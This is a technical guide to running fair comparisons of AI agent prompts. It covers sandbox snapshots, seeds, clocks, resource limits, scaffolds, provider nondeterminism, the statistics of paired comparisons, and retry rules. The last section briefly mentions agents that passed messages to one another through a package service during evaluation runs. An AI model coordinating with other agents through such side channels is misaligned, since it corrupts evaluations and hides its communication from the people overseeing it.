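Branching works best when the variants differ only from step *t* onward. If the team is testing whether a reminder just before the final report helps, the first 40 minutes follow the same procedure with or without it, so branching measures the reminder's whole effect. The team still needs histories from many tasks, because four branches from one history share whatever went well or badly before step *t* and can't be counted as four independent runs.

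### Shared random numbers and clocks

Programs usually get random numbers from a generator that computes each number from a value it keeps in memory, called its state. A memory snapshot includes that state, so every copy restored from the snapshot produces the same sequence of numbers until one copy uses more of them than the others or reseeds its generator. This mainly affects programs that were already running when the snapshot was taken, because a program started after the restore normally gets a new seed.

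Copies can also share an outdated clock. If the clock continues from the moment of the snapshot, a sandbox restored three days later will be three days behind, so it can reject valid security certificates and put the wrong dates on its results. According to Prisma, a database company that uses Firecracker, an optional setting moves the clock forward when the sandbox resumes. But a running command that calculates its deadline from the date may then time out immediately.

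Shared random numbers can help when comparing variants. If two branches shuffle the data in the same order, the shuffle can't explain a difference between their results. But shared random numbers are harmful when the team wants to know how much results vary. If the team restores one snapshot five times and each Python session resamples the data at random to estimate the uncertainty in its result, all five sessions may draw the same samples. The result will then look more stable than it is.

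The consequences for security are more serious. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* identifies two problems that snapshots create, cryptographic secrets saved in memory and the loss of uniqueness in copies. If a program generates an encryption key from copied random state, every copy may generate the same key. A secret created before the snapshot will be the same in every copy. Sandman's sandboxes, for example, hold their own access tokens. If a team took a memory snapshot of a sandbox that already held its token and didn't replace the token, the same one would open every copy.

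Copies may also have the same memory layout, according to *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021). Operating systems randomize this layout to make bugs harder to exploit, so an attacker who learns it in one copy could use it to attack the others.

Part of the remedy is to signal to the restored system that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies an identifier that changes whenever someone restores or clones a virtual machine, but not after an ordinary pause. Linux can respond by reseeding the kernel's random number generator. Reseeding doesn't change the random numbers, identifiers and tokens that programs already hold in memory, as Chalios warns in Firecracker's documentation. He describes VMClock, a newer virtual device with a counter that programs can watch to know when to reseed. In early 2026, users of standard Linux kernels still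 had to add the necessary patches themselves. Neither signal would help in DeltaBox, which copies processes inside a virtual machine that keeps running.

AWS recommends creating identifiers, secrets and random values only after the copy has started, and replacing any that already exist. It also advises using cryptographic libraries that get their randomness from the kernel, and provides a patched version of the OpenSSL library for use with snapshots.

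The reproduction team should treat randomness for security differently from randomness for the analysis. After each restore, and before the agent continues, a script should correct the clock and create new tokens and keys from the kernel's random number generator. For the analysis, the team should choose and record the seeds, using the same seed for both prompts in a pair and a different one for each repetition. This is easiest if no analysis program is running when the team takes the snapshot, because each new program can then receive its seed when it starts. A disk snapshot is then usually enough and avoids copying random state from memory, though the team still has to replace keys and seeds saved in files.

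## Which conditions must match between two variants

A comparison of two prompts is fair if the team deliberately changes only the prompt and fixes or balances everything else that can affect the score. Fixing a condition means giving it the same value in both runs of a pair, as with the shared seeds. Balancing it means letting it vary in the same way for both prompts. For example, the team can't control how busy the model provider is, but it can run both prompts on task 17 at the same time.

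An experiment at Amazon illustrates why two variants should differ in only one condition. Yan and colleagues ran six pairs of training runs, each comparing the original grading system with a version that filtered the tasks, reused sandboxes, and used access tokens. Models trained with the new version solved 2.33 percentage points fewer of the tasks kept out of training, on average. The researchers had fixed their analysis in advance, but they couldn't tell which of the three changes, if any, had lowered the score because they had made them all at once.

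The rule covers only the conditions the team sets. Both prompts should get the same time limit, but the team shouldn't try to equalise how long their runs take. Prompt B's runs will take longer because B includes a request for a second analysis, and that extra time is part of B's effect.

### What the sandbox fixes

| Condition | How to match it | Does the sandbox fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Same digest | Yes |
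| Packages the agent installs | Same mirror with frozen contents | Only if the mirror is frozen |
| Data | Same files, identified by hash | Yes |
| Clock | Same time zone, both runs on the same day | Time zone only |
| Seeds | Same seed within a pair | Only if the team sets them |
| Processor and memory | Same guaranteed amount and same ceiling | Yes, if something enforces them |
| Time limit | Same limit, counted from the same moment | Partly; the scaffold usually keeps the time |
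| Network | Same policy, tested from inside | Yes |
| Hardware | Same type of machine | No |
| Concurrency | Same number of runs at once, with both prompts mixed | No |
| Scaffold | Same version of the code | No |
| Model version | Same dated version and provider | No |
| Sampling settings | Explicit values instead of defaults | No |
| Provider load | Both runs of a pair at the same time | No |

Both variants should see the same date, which is easy to overlook. A sandbox normally takes the date from its host, so a script that selects "the last 30 days" of a dataset will select different rows next month. Setting a false date would fix this but can break secure connections, so running both variants on the same day is simpler.

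Hardware matters mostly because it affects speed. Of two machines with two processors each, one may finish an analysis in half the time, which matters when runs have a time limit. If the team can't get identical machines, it should assign runs to machines at random so that neither prompt systematically gets faster ones.

The effect of a time limit also depends on how quickly the model provider replies, because the clock keeps running while the agent waits. A token limit avoids this, since slow replies don't use up tokens. In the benchmark runs that the research organisation Epoch AI documents on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, each attempt gets 2 million tokens of new input and output and 20 million tokens of input that the provider has already processed and stored. The reproduction team could combine a token limit for the model with a time limit for each command to stop scripts that never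 finish.

### The same code, different verdicts

Even a correct answer can fail under the wrong conditions. Yan and colleagues graded the reference patches, the known correct fixes, for all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems while varying eight conditions:

- the limit on processor time
- the number of processor cores
- the memory ceiling
- outgoing network access
- the user account
- the size of shared memory
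- the seed for Python's hashing, which can change the order in which a program goes through a set of items
- the time zone

Eight conditions with two settings each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The researchers tested 16 of them and graded every patch twice in each. They chose the 16 so that they could separate each condition's effect from the effects of the other conditions and from the joint effect of any two. If two conditions matter only in combination, the results narrow the cause to a group of possible pairs but can't identify which pair, so the researchers checked the logs for every verdict that changed.

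Of the 500 patches, 481 passed under every condition. Fifteen passed under some conditions and failed under others, 11 because of network access and four because of the processor settings. Two always failed because of a problem with their images, and two gave inconsistent results even when the conditions stayed the same. So blocking the network could lower a perfect score by about two points with no change to the code. On SWE-Gym, the other set of programming tasks, the results for 115 of 2,401 reference patches (4.8%) depended on the conditions.

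Memory limits also caused failures there. Twenty-two tasks involving Modin, a library for analysing large tables, ran out of memory with 8 GB and passed with 16 GB. Amazon's sandboxes used little memory on average, but an average doesn't reveal peaks like these.

Code written by an agent can be more sensitive to the test environment than a reference patch. Yan and colleagues saw agents' patches that installed stand-in packages and passed or failed depending on which user account ran the tests.

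If both prompts are tested under the same conditions, a task that rejects every correct answer counts equally against each. But it still wastes two runs and shrinks the measured difference between the prompts. If 20 of the 200 tasks are impossible, a 10-point advantage on the other 180 becomes 9 points overall.

### Checks before the first run

Amazon's grader check requires a known correct answer to pass and an empty one to fail. It finds many of these tasks if the team runs it under the experiment's exact conditions. Amazon grades each answer twice in fresh sandboxes, and repeats this in reused sandboxes if the job will reuse them. One task, a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, failed the check with the network blocked but could have passed with it open.

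For the reproduction tasks, submitting the published number tests only the grader, not whether that number can be computed inside the sandbox. If the team has a working script for a task, it should run the script with the agent's image, memory and time limit and confirm that the output passes. It should also submit a plausible wrong number to check that the grader's tolerance isn't too wide.

The team should remove faulty tasks for both prompts before running either one. Removing them afterwards could let the team favour one prompt, even unintentionally, through its choice of tasks. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because they don't run reliably on its systems. Using another leaderboard's results for GPT-5 Mini, it calculated that excluding them would change the score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI used 477 of the problems for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for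 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their published scores don't cover quite the same test.

Reproducing a published score also checks the whole system at once. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, validated its setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding agent. A mismatch would have indicated a fault but not its location. CAIS also documents its hardware and resource settings because these may affect the results.

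### How much memory to allow

A container has two memory settings. The guaranteed amount is what the cluster reserves for it in advance. The ceiling is the point at which the kernel kills a process in the container for using too much. (Processor time is more forgiving, since code that reaches its ceiling merely slows down.)

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much these settings affect scores. Anthropic had been running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, on its own Kubernetes cluster. The scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

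The benchmark recommends processor and memory amounts for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated each figure as both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling, so a momentary spike in memory use could kill a container that might otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's sandbox provider followed the same specification but enforced it less strictly, allowing such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit, keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. Infrastructure failures fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score rose by 6 points between strict enforcement and no limit (p < 0.01).

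Up to three times the recommended resources, scores stayed within the range of chance variation (p = 0.40), even though infrastructure failures fell by 3.7 percentage points. Most of the runs that had crashed would have given a wrong answer anyway. When the limit was then removed, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented failure had become a success, that would explain less than half of this rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

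Extra resources on Terminal-Bench first made the test more reliable and then, beyond about three times the recommended amount, made it easier. There is no reason to expect the same multiple on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic raised the memory to five times the baseline and the score rose by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction on Terminal-Bench, but its size varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

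Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes, but narrow enough that scores at the guaranteed amount and at the ceiling differ by no more than noise. This is sensible, but a small team with few runs will have so much noise that almost any two ceilings will appear to give the same score. Peak memory use in a few trial runs is a better guide for setting the ceiling.

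Sandman sets the guaranteed memory and the memory ceiling to the same value, 8 GB, which Anthropic warns against. This works for most of its tasks because they need far less. Memory above a run's peak use protects the run, whether it comes from a high ceiling or a generous guarantee. With a ceiling above the guarantee, the cluster doesn't have to reserve memory that most runs never use, but the machine itself can run out if many containers exceed their guarantees at once.

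Anthropic also suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. That warning applies if the team compares prompt B's score with a score from another paper, but not directly to its comparison of prompts A and B, which it runs under matched settings.

### Equal limits can still favour one variant

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works even under the tight limit. So even when every model gets the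 same amount of memory, that amount determines which approaches can succeed.

The same could happen with the two prompts. Suppose an agent following prompt B keeps the first analysis in memory while it repeats the work from the raw data, so it needs 7 GB while prompt A's agent needs 4 GB. B's runs would crash under a 6 GB memory limit and A would win, but B may win if the limit is 12 GB.

The first result is fair if the team's researchers will use the agent on machines with 6 GB, because the crashes are then a real drawback of prompt B. It won't carry over to larger machines, since the memory limit produced it. The team should choose a limit that resembles the intended use, then rerun a sample of tasks with twice the memory. If the gap between the prompts changes noticeably, the team should conclude that the better prompt depends on the memory available.

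### The scaffold

Changing the scaffold can affect benchmark scores more than changing the model. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone changes SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of the benchmark, Epoch AI says the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

The effect can be even larger on research tasks. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) gave agents 48 machine learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to improve on the published results using one H100 GPU per run. The researchers compared a scaffold based on one from METR with their own, which explores several solutions in parallel, abandons weak ones and analyses failures before trying again. With four six-hour attempts per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs with the first scaffold and 33.9% with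 the second.

The scaffold even affected which model looked better. With the METR-based scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5, 24.5% to 9.4%. With the researchers' own scaffold and two twelve-hour attempts, GPT-5 won, 49.0% to 19.8%. Since the time allowance also changed, the scaffold may not explain the whole reversal. The two scaffolds also differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which feature helped.

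*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, found a similar pattern after testing 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems. On tasks that required setting up and running experiments from papers, GPT-5 scored 24.8 points higher than the earlier model o3 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. In Smolagents Coder, another general scaffold, switching to GPT-5 notably lowered performance. The researchers suggest OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for the simple loop, but they haven't tested this.

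A team comparing two prompts should run both on the same version of the same scaffold and record that version. Two models are harder to compare, because any shared scaffold may suit one better. Epoch AI describes two options: a standard scaffold, which makes models easier to compare, and each developer's own product, which better shows what its model can do. A team that needs both a direct comparison and a better picture of what each model can do has to run both experiments.

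Upgrading a scaffold can also make older results incomparable with new ones. In February 2026, Epoch AI changed its SWE-bench scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly. It gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and left the older results out of its default graph. If the reproduction team improves its scaffold after testing prompt A, it should retest prompt A.

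### The model behind the interface

Providers often offer a model under a general name that they can later point to a newer version, just as a publisher can with an image tag. The team should request a dated version if one exists. In its plots, AstaBench marks the models that lack a dated version.

The API used to call the model also affects scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer API, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the widely copied OpenAI one.

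Many companies sell access to nominally the same open-weight model. When Epoch AI sent the same science questions to several of them, some cut replies short, returned empty ones or refused requests that exceeded a rate limit. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong, which sharply lowered some providers' results. A prompt that makes more requests is more likely to hit a rate limit, so scoring refusals as wrong answers could lower prompt B's score because it is more thorough.

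OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort. When requests went to Amazon's service through an intermediary called OpenRouter, the setting didn't arrive correctly, and all three levels performed the same. A team comparing the levels this way would have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference. Before comparing settings, it is worth confirming that the setting has some visible effect, such as a change in the number of tokens the model uses.

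Default settings may also differ. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Epoch AI found that popular testing programs used default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same set of science questions, and worded their prompts differently. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures itself, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance.

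Provider load is the condition the team can least control. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because replies slow down in heavy traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days. That averages out the variation only if each session includes both prompts. If prompt A always runs at night and prompt B during office hours, more days of testing won't remove the bias.

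### Why identical requests get different replies

The same request often produces different text even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way servers handle many users at once.

Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to so large a number, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token, and a different order usually changes the total only slightly.

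To save time, a server processes several users' requests as a batch. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the server. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many others are waiting, even though no information passes between users. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

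Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent's run, a small difference like this can lead to a different command and then to a different analysis.

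The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new method was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the method, which the company hadn't fully optimised.

A team can adopt this method if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but not if it uses a commercial provider. Lowering the temperature is no substitute, because the Feynman test shows that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee deterministic execution, although Moukpe and colleagues describe their settings of 0.1 to 0.3 as providing it.

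Repeatable replies would help the team investigate a strange run, because the team could reproduce it. They would help less with comparing prompts, because each prompt would have only one fixed attempt at each task, and that attempt might be lucky. To learn how a prompt usually performs, the team needs several attempts that can vary.

### Holding the literature fixed

If an agent searches for papers, the literature available to it is another condition that must match, and it changes every day. Suppose prompt A runs in October and prompt B in November, and somebody publishes a correction to the paper behind task 17 between the two runs. Only prompt B's agent can find the correction.

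AstaBench gives every agent search tools that return only papers from before a set date. The cutoff is October 17, 2024 for one set of biology questions and June 1, 2025 for a set of computer science searches. For a task of building a table from several papers, the tool searches only the papers on a given list.

Shared tools also make a win easier to interpret. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent that wins with its own search engine may simply have had better papers to read. Their leaderboard therefore states whether each agent used the standard tools, added its own tools to the standard search, or replaced the search.

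A cutoff date can't remove what a model learned in training, so a newer model may already know the results of papers that the search tool hides. The database can also add older papers later or change how it ranks results. These database changes should be minor for two prompts tested within the same week, but a team that wants to repeat the comparison next year should save the results of each search as well as the cutoff date.

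If the team adds a search tool to the reproduction agent, it should set each task's search cutoff to a date before the result was first published, including as a preprint. Both variants can then search the same literature, and the answer stays out of the search results.

### A record for each run

Much of this is impossible to reconstruct afterwards, so the scaffold should save a record for every run. For prompt B's first attempt at task 17, it might look like this, with invented values:

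```
run           task 17, prompt B, attempt 1
started       2026-10-05 09:14 UTC, same time as prompt A
image         sha256:4be1...
packages      mirror frozen 2026-09-28; installed list saved
data          data.csv, sha256:a07c...
clock         host date, time zone UTC
seeds         analysis 1701, Python hashing 0
processor     2 guaranteed, 2 maximum
memory        4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB maximum, peak 7.1 GB
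time          limit 60 min from sandbox ready
              used 41 min: model 29, commands 12
network       mirror only, connection test passed
machine       type m-16, kernel 6.8.0-45, no GPU
concurrency   20 runs: 10 prompt A, 10 prompt B
scaffold      commit 9d2f61c
prompt        sha256:c35d...
model         example-model-2026-08-14, developer's own API
sampling      temperature 1.0, reasoning effort high
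tokens        412,000 in, 38,000 out
search        no search tool
ended         agent submitted an answer, no retries
```

Some entries record what happened during the run, in addition to the team's settings. Peak memory shows how close the run came to its memory limit. Separate times for the model and the commands show whether the provider or the agent's code slowed the run. Token counts let the team calculate costs for both prompts from the same price list. AstaBench calculates costs from a saved copy of providers' prices, so a price cut between two tests doesn't make the agent look more efficient.

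As with the image, a name isn't enough to identify the packages, the data or the scaffold, so each needs a hash or version identifier. AstaBench likewise logs the exact version of its code and data. The team should also store the full prompt and the conversation, since a hash can show that two prompts differ but not how they differ.

Before anyone looks at the scores, a short script should compare the recorded settings of the two runs for each task. Only the prompt should differ. If another setting differs, the team should rerun both, because rerunning only one would mean the two runs happened on different days.

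## How to measure the difference between two variants

Suppose the team has matched every condition it can, and the agent solves 104 of the 200 tasks with prompt A and 116 with prompt B. The difference of 6 percentage points may come from the prompt or from luck, because the same agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task under identical conditions.

### How much identical runs vary

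In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two temperatures. They evaluated each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. Even with identical settings, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

Runs usually diverged almost immediately. In one example at temperature 0, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased the next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place, and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

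Temperature 0 can also change what the team is measuring. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. The standard deviation between evaluations was 1.0 point at both settings, so temperature 0 lowered the model's score without reducing the noise.

Results vary even more on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. With few tasks, one task can create an apparent lead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks in a single run, helped by a lead of 0.300 on one of them.

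In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single machine learning task, in which an agent improves code that trains a model to predict late flights. The score is the probability that the trained model ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They tested three agents, each with two language models, and ran each agent-model pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

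Running three attempts and choosing the best one that followed the task's rules still raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. This worked because the researchers could score each attempt on separate data before choosing. The reproduction team can't do this when it uses the agent on a new paper, because it has no independent score to choose by.

### Planning the comparison

Before the first run, the team should write down its measure of success, the number of runs, and how it will treat failures. If each task gets several attempts, the measure could be the average success rate, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or the chance that all *k* succeed. If *c* of *m* attempts at a task succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*), where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of *m* attempts.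 The estimated chance that all *k* succeed is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*).

These measures can differ greatly. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' combinations, the agent's average success rate was 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. A prompt that encourages unusual approaches might raise the chance of at least one success and lower the chance of succeeding every time. If researchers will run the reproduction agent once per paper, the average success rate is the right measure.

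The team should also decide in advance when to stop. If it checks the scores after every 20 tasks and stops as soon as B is clearly ahead, B has ten chances to look better by luck.

The team should run both prompts on every task, so that neither gets an easier set. It should run them at about the same time on each task and choose at random which one starts first. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran every pairing on every machine in their main experiment. Their comparison of a larger model with a smaller one is weaker because they ran the smaller model a day earlier, when the provider's software or load may have been different.

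Before comparing A with B, the team should compare A with itself. It runs each task twice with prompt A, labels the attempts A1 and A2, and treats them exactly as it will treat A and B. A large difference between their results would suggest a fault in the setup, such as A1 always getting the faster machine.

Suppose A1 and A2, two runs of the same prompt, disagree on 40 of the 200 tasks, with 21 wins for A2 and 19 for A1. The gap is only 1 point, but it could have been larger by chance. Because the runs disagree on 20% of tasks, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(0.20/200), or 3.2 points. About 95% of such comparisons would give a gap within 6.2 points of zero. B's 6-point lead over A falls within that range, so chance alone could produce a gap that large.

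*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents from Huawei, found that two evaluations of one agent differed by 1.6 points, with 178 tasks per evaluation and two runs per task. This difference depends on the agent and the tasks, so the team needs to measure its own.

### The calculation for 200 tasks

With one run of each prompt per task, the results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
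|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 86 | 18 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 66 |

A's success rate is (86 + 18)/200 = 52%, and B's is (86 + 30)/200 = 58%. For a paired comparison, the team records each task's difference as +1 if only B succeeds, −1 if only A succeeds, and 0 if they agree. The mean of these differences is (30 − 18)/200 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

Squaring the differences gives 48 ones and 152 zeros, so the variance of the differences is 48/200 − 0.06² = 0.2364. The standard error is √(0.2364/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 3.4, or about −0.7 to 12.7 points.

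If the team treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the standard error would be √[(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.42)/200], or 5.0 points, and the interval would run from about −3.7 to 15.7. Pairing helps because the two prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Without pairing, the team would need about 417 tasks per prompt for the same precision.

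Another way to see the uncertainty is to look only at the 48 tasks on which the two prompts' results differ. If the prompts were equally good overall, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about 11% of the time.

The data favour B, but they are compatible with no improvement or with a large one. If B took no extra time, adopting it would be reasonable. But B makes the agent repeat its analysis, so the team should decide beforehand how many points of improvement would justify the extra time. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the prompts are equally good. To claim that, the team would have to choose the largest difference it considers unimportant, such as 3 points, and find that the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points.

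Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take 1.96² × 0.2364/0.03², or about 1,000 tasks. If the true gain is 6 points, about 515 tasks would give an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero. Both calculations assume that the prompts' results differ about as often on the new tasks as on the first 200.

### More tasks or more repeats

Repeated runs reduce some of the uncertainty but not all of it. Let the task effect be B's long-run success rate on a task minus A's. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each prompt per task, the variance of the mean difference is:

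**[Var(task effects) + mean(within-task variance of A + within-task variance of B)/*K*] / *n***

The square root of this is the standard error. Var(task effects) measures how much B's benefit varies from task to task. Within-task variance measures how much one prompt's result varies when it repeats the same task. For a prompt that succeeds on a task with probability *p*, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Repeating each task reduces only the within-task contribution to the standard error, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

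A single run per prompt can't separate within-task variance from the variance of the task effects, but comparing A with itself can. If A passes a task with probability *p*, two attempts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of one attempt. The 40 disagreements in 200 tasks therefore put A's average within-task variance at 0.10. If B is equally noisy, their within-task variances add up to 0.20. Subtracting that from the total variance of 0.2364 leaves about 0.036 for the task effects.

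The table compares this case with one in which B helps a lot on some tasks and hurts on others. In that second case, the variance is 0.16 between tasks and 0.0764 within them. Both cases have the same standard error with one run per task.

| Tasks | Runs per prompt and task | Total runs | Standard error if B's effect is similar across tasks | Standard error if it varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
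| 200 | 1 | 400 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 2 | 800 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are at least as good as repeats. Repeats make sense when the team has run out of tasks or preparing another one costs more than running an existing one several times. They help most when B's effect is similar across tasks and individual runs are noisy. But with 200 tasks, the standard error can't fall below about 1.3 points in the first case or 2.8 in the second, however often the team repeats them.

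If the team runs 200 tasks five times each, it should average the repeats of each task and then compare the 200 averages. Treating the 1,000 runs as separate tasks would give a standard error of 1.5 points, but the correct figure is 3.0 when variant B's effect varies widely from task to task. Tasks that share a paper or dataset shouldn't be treated as independent either, because a prompt that fails on one may fail on the others for the same reason.

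Bjarnason and colleagues give sample sizes for the full set of 500 problems. At the median noise level in their experiments, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine evaluations of each agent, or 9,000 runs for two agents, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 evaluations of each. These numbers come from the variation between evaluations of the same 500 problems, so they cover only within-task variance. They are suitable for comparing agents on those problems, but they understate the uncertainty about other problems of the same kind.

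### Giving both variants the same random draws

Part of the within-task variance comes from the random choice of tokens. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. A common sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total. Coupled token generation uses the same random numbers for two models at each step, so they choose the same token if they assign the same probabilities.

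Each model still behaves as it would on its own, so the expected difference between them doesn't change. The variance of the measured difference can fall, however. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, express this as:

**Var(independent) = Var(coupled) + 2 × Cov(score of A, score of B)**

The covariance is positive if the shared numbers tend to make both models right or both wrong. In one comparison of Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as compressed copies of one original, and was essentially zero for very different models.

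The experiments used multiple-choice questions, mathematics, short programming problems and chat, but not agents. Coupling would probably help less in a long agent run, because once prompt B leads to a different command than prompt A, the two conversations differ and each shared random number affects unrelated choices in them. Coupling also would not reduce the variation in B's benefit between tasks.

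Coupling, like Thinking Machines' method for repeatable replies, is usually practical only with an open-weight model that the team runs on its own machines. It is also easiest when both variants use the same set of tokens, which is always the case for two prompts on one model but often not for models from different developers.

Coupling can change the result if the measure is how often a judge prefers one answer to another. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers or declare a tie. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy shared first place with independent draws, but the original ranked first alone with coupled draws. The researchers suggest this is partly because coupling produces more ties, which lower win rates. If the reproduction team grades written reports this way, it should choose the sampling method along with the measure and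 not switch later.

### Failed runs and selective retries

Infrastructure failures affected up to 5.8% of runs in Anthropic's resource experiment, and a failure rate that high can be as large as the difference a team wants to detect. Counting failed runs as wrong answers can penalise one prompt unfairly, but excluding or repeating them can also bias the comparison if the decision to do so depends on the score.

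Suppose somebody reruns 20 of prompt B's failures because they seem unlucky. If 30% of the reruns succeed, B gains six tasks, or 3 points. That would be half of B's lead, and it would come entirely from reruns that A didn't get.

Dropping failed runs can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of B's failures are crashes because its second analysis used too much memory, and A solved only two of those tasks. If the team drops all 20 tasks for both prompts, A has 102 successes out of 180 and B still has 116. B's lead grows from 6 points to 7.8 because the team removed only tasks that B failed. Prompt B caused these crashes, so they should count as failures.

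The team needs a rule for which failures count against the agent, based on their cause. Software should apply this rule without access to the score. Exceeding an agreed memory or time limit counts against the agent, but a breakdown of the computing system doesn't.

Yang and colleagues followed such a rule. When a model server stopped or a machine reached its process limit, they kept the affected runs but excluded them from the analysis, and reran each once with the same task, variant and seed. In an early experiment, three runs crashed because the conversation had become too long for the model. They gave this outcome its own status and counted it as a failure to submit an answer, since the agent had used up the available space.

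When something like a server restart interrupts a run, the reproduction team should rerun both prompts on that task, as it does when their settings don't match. It should replace both results, whatever they were, and limit the number of retries. An hour-long run is more likely to be interrupted than a 20-minute one, so retrying until a run finishes would favour quick attempts.

Some runs may still have no result after the last retry. The team should report how many there are for each prompt and calculate the difference twice, counting the missing results first as failures and then as successes. If four of B's 84 apparent failures are actually missing results, B leads by 6 points when they count as failures and by 8 when they count as successes.

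### When runs influence one another

The formulas above assume that one run doesn't affect another. The agents that exchanged messages through OpenAI's package service broke this assumption. If one agent finds a solution and tells ten others, the result is closer to one independent success than eleven.

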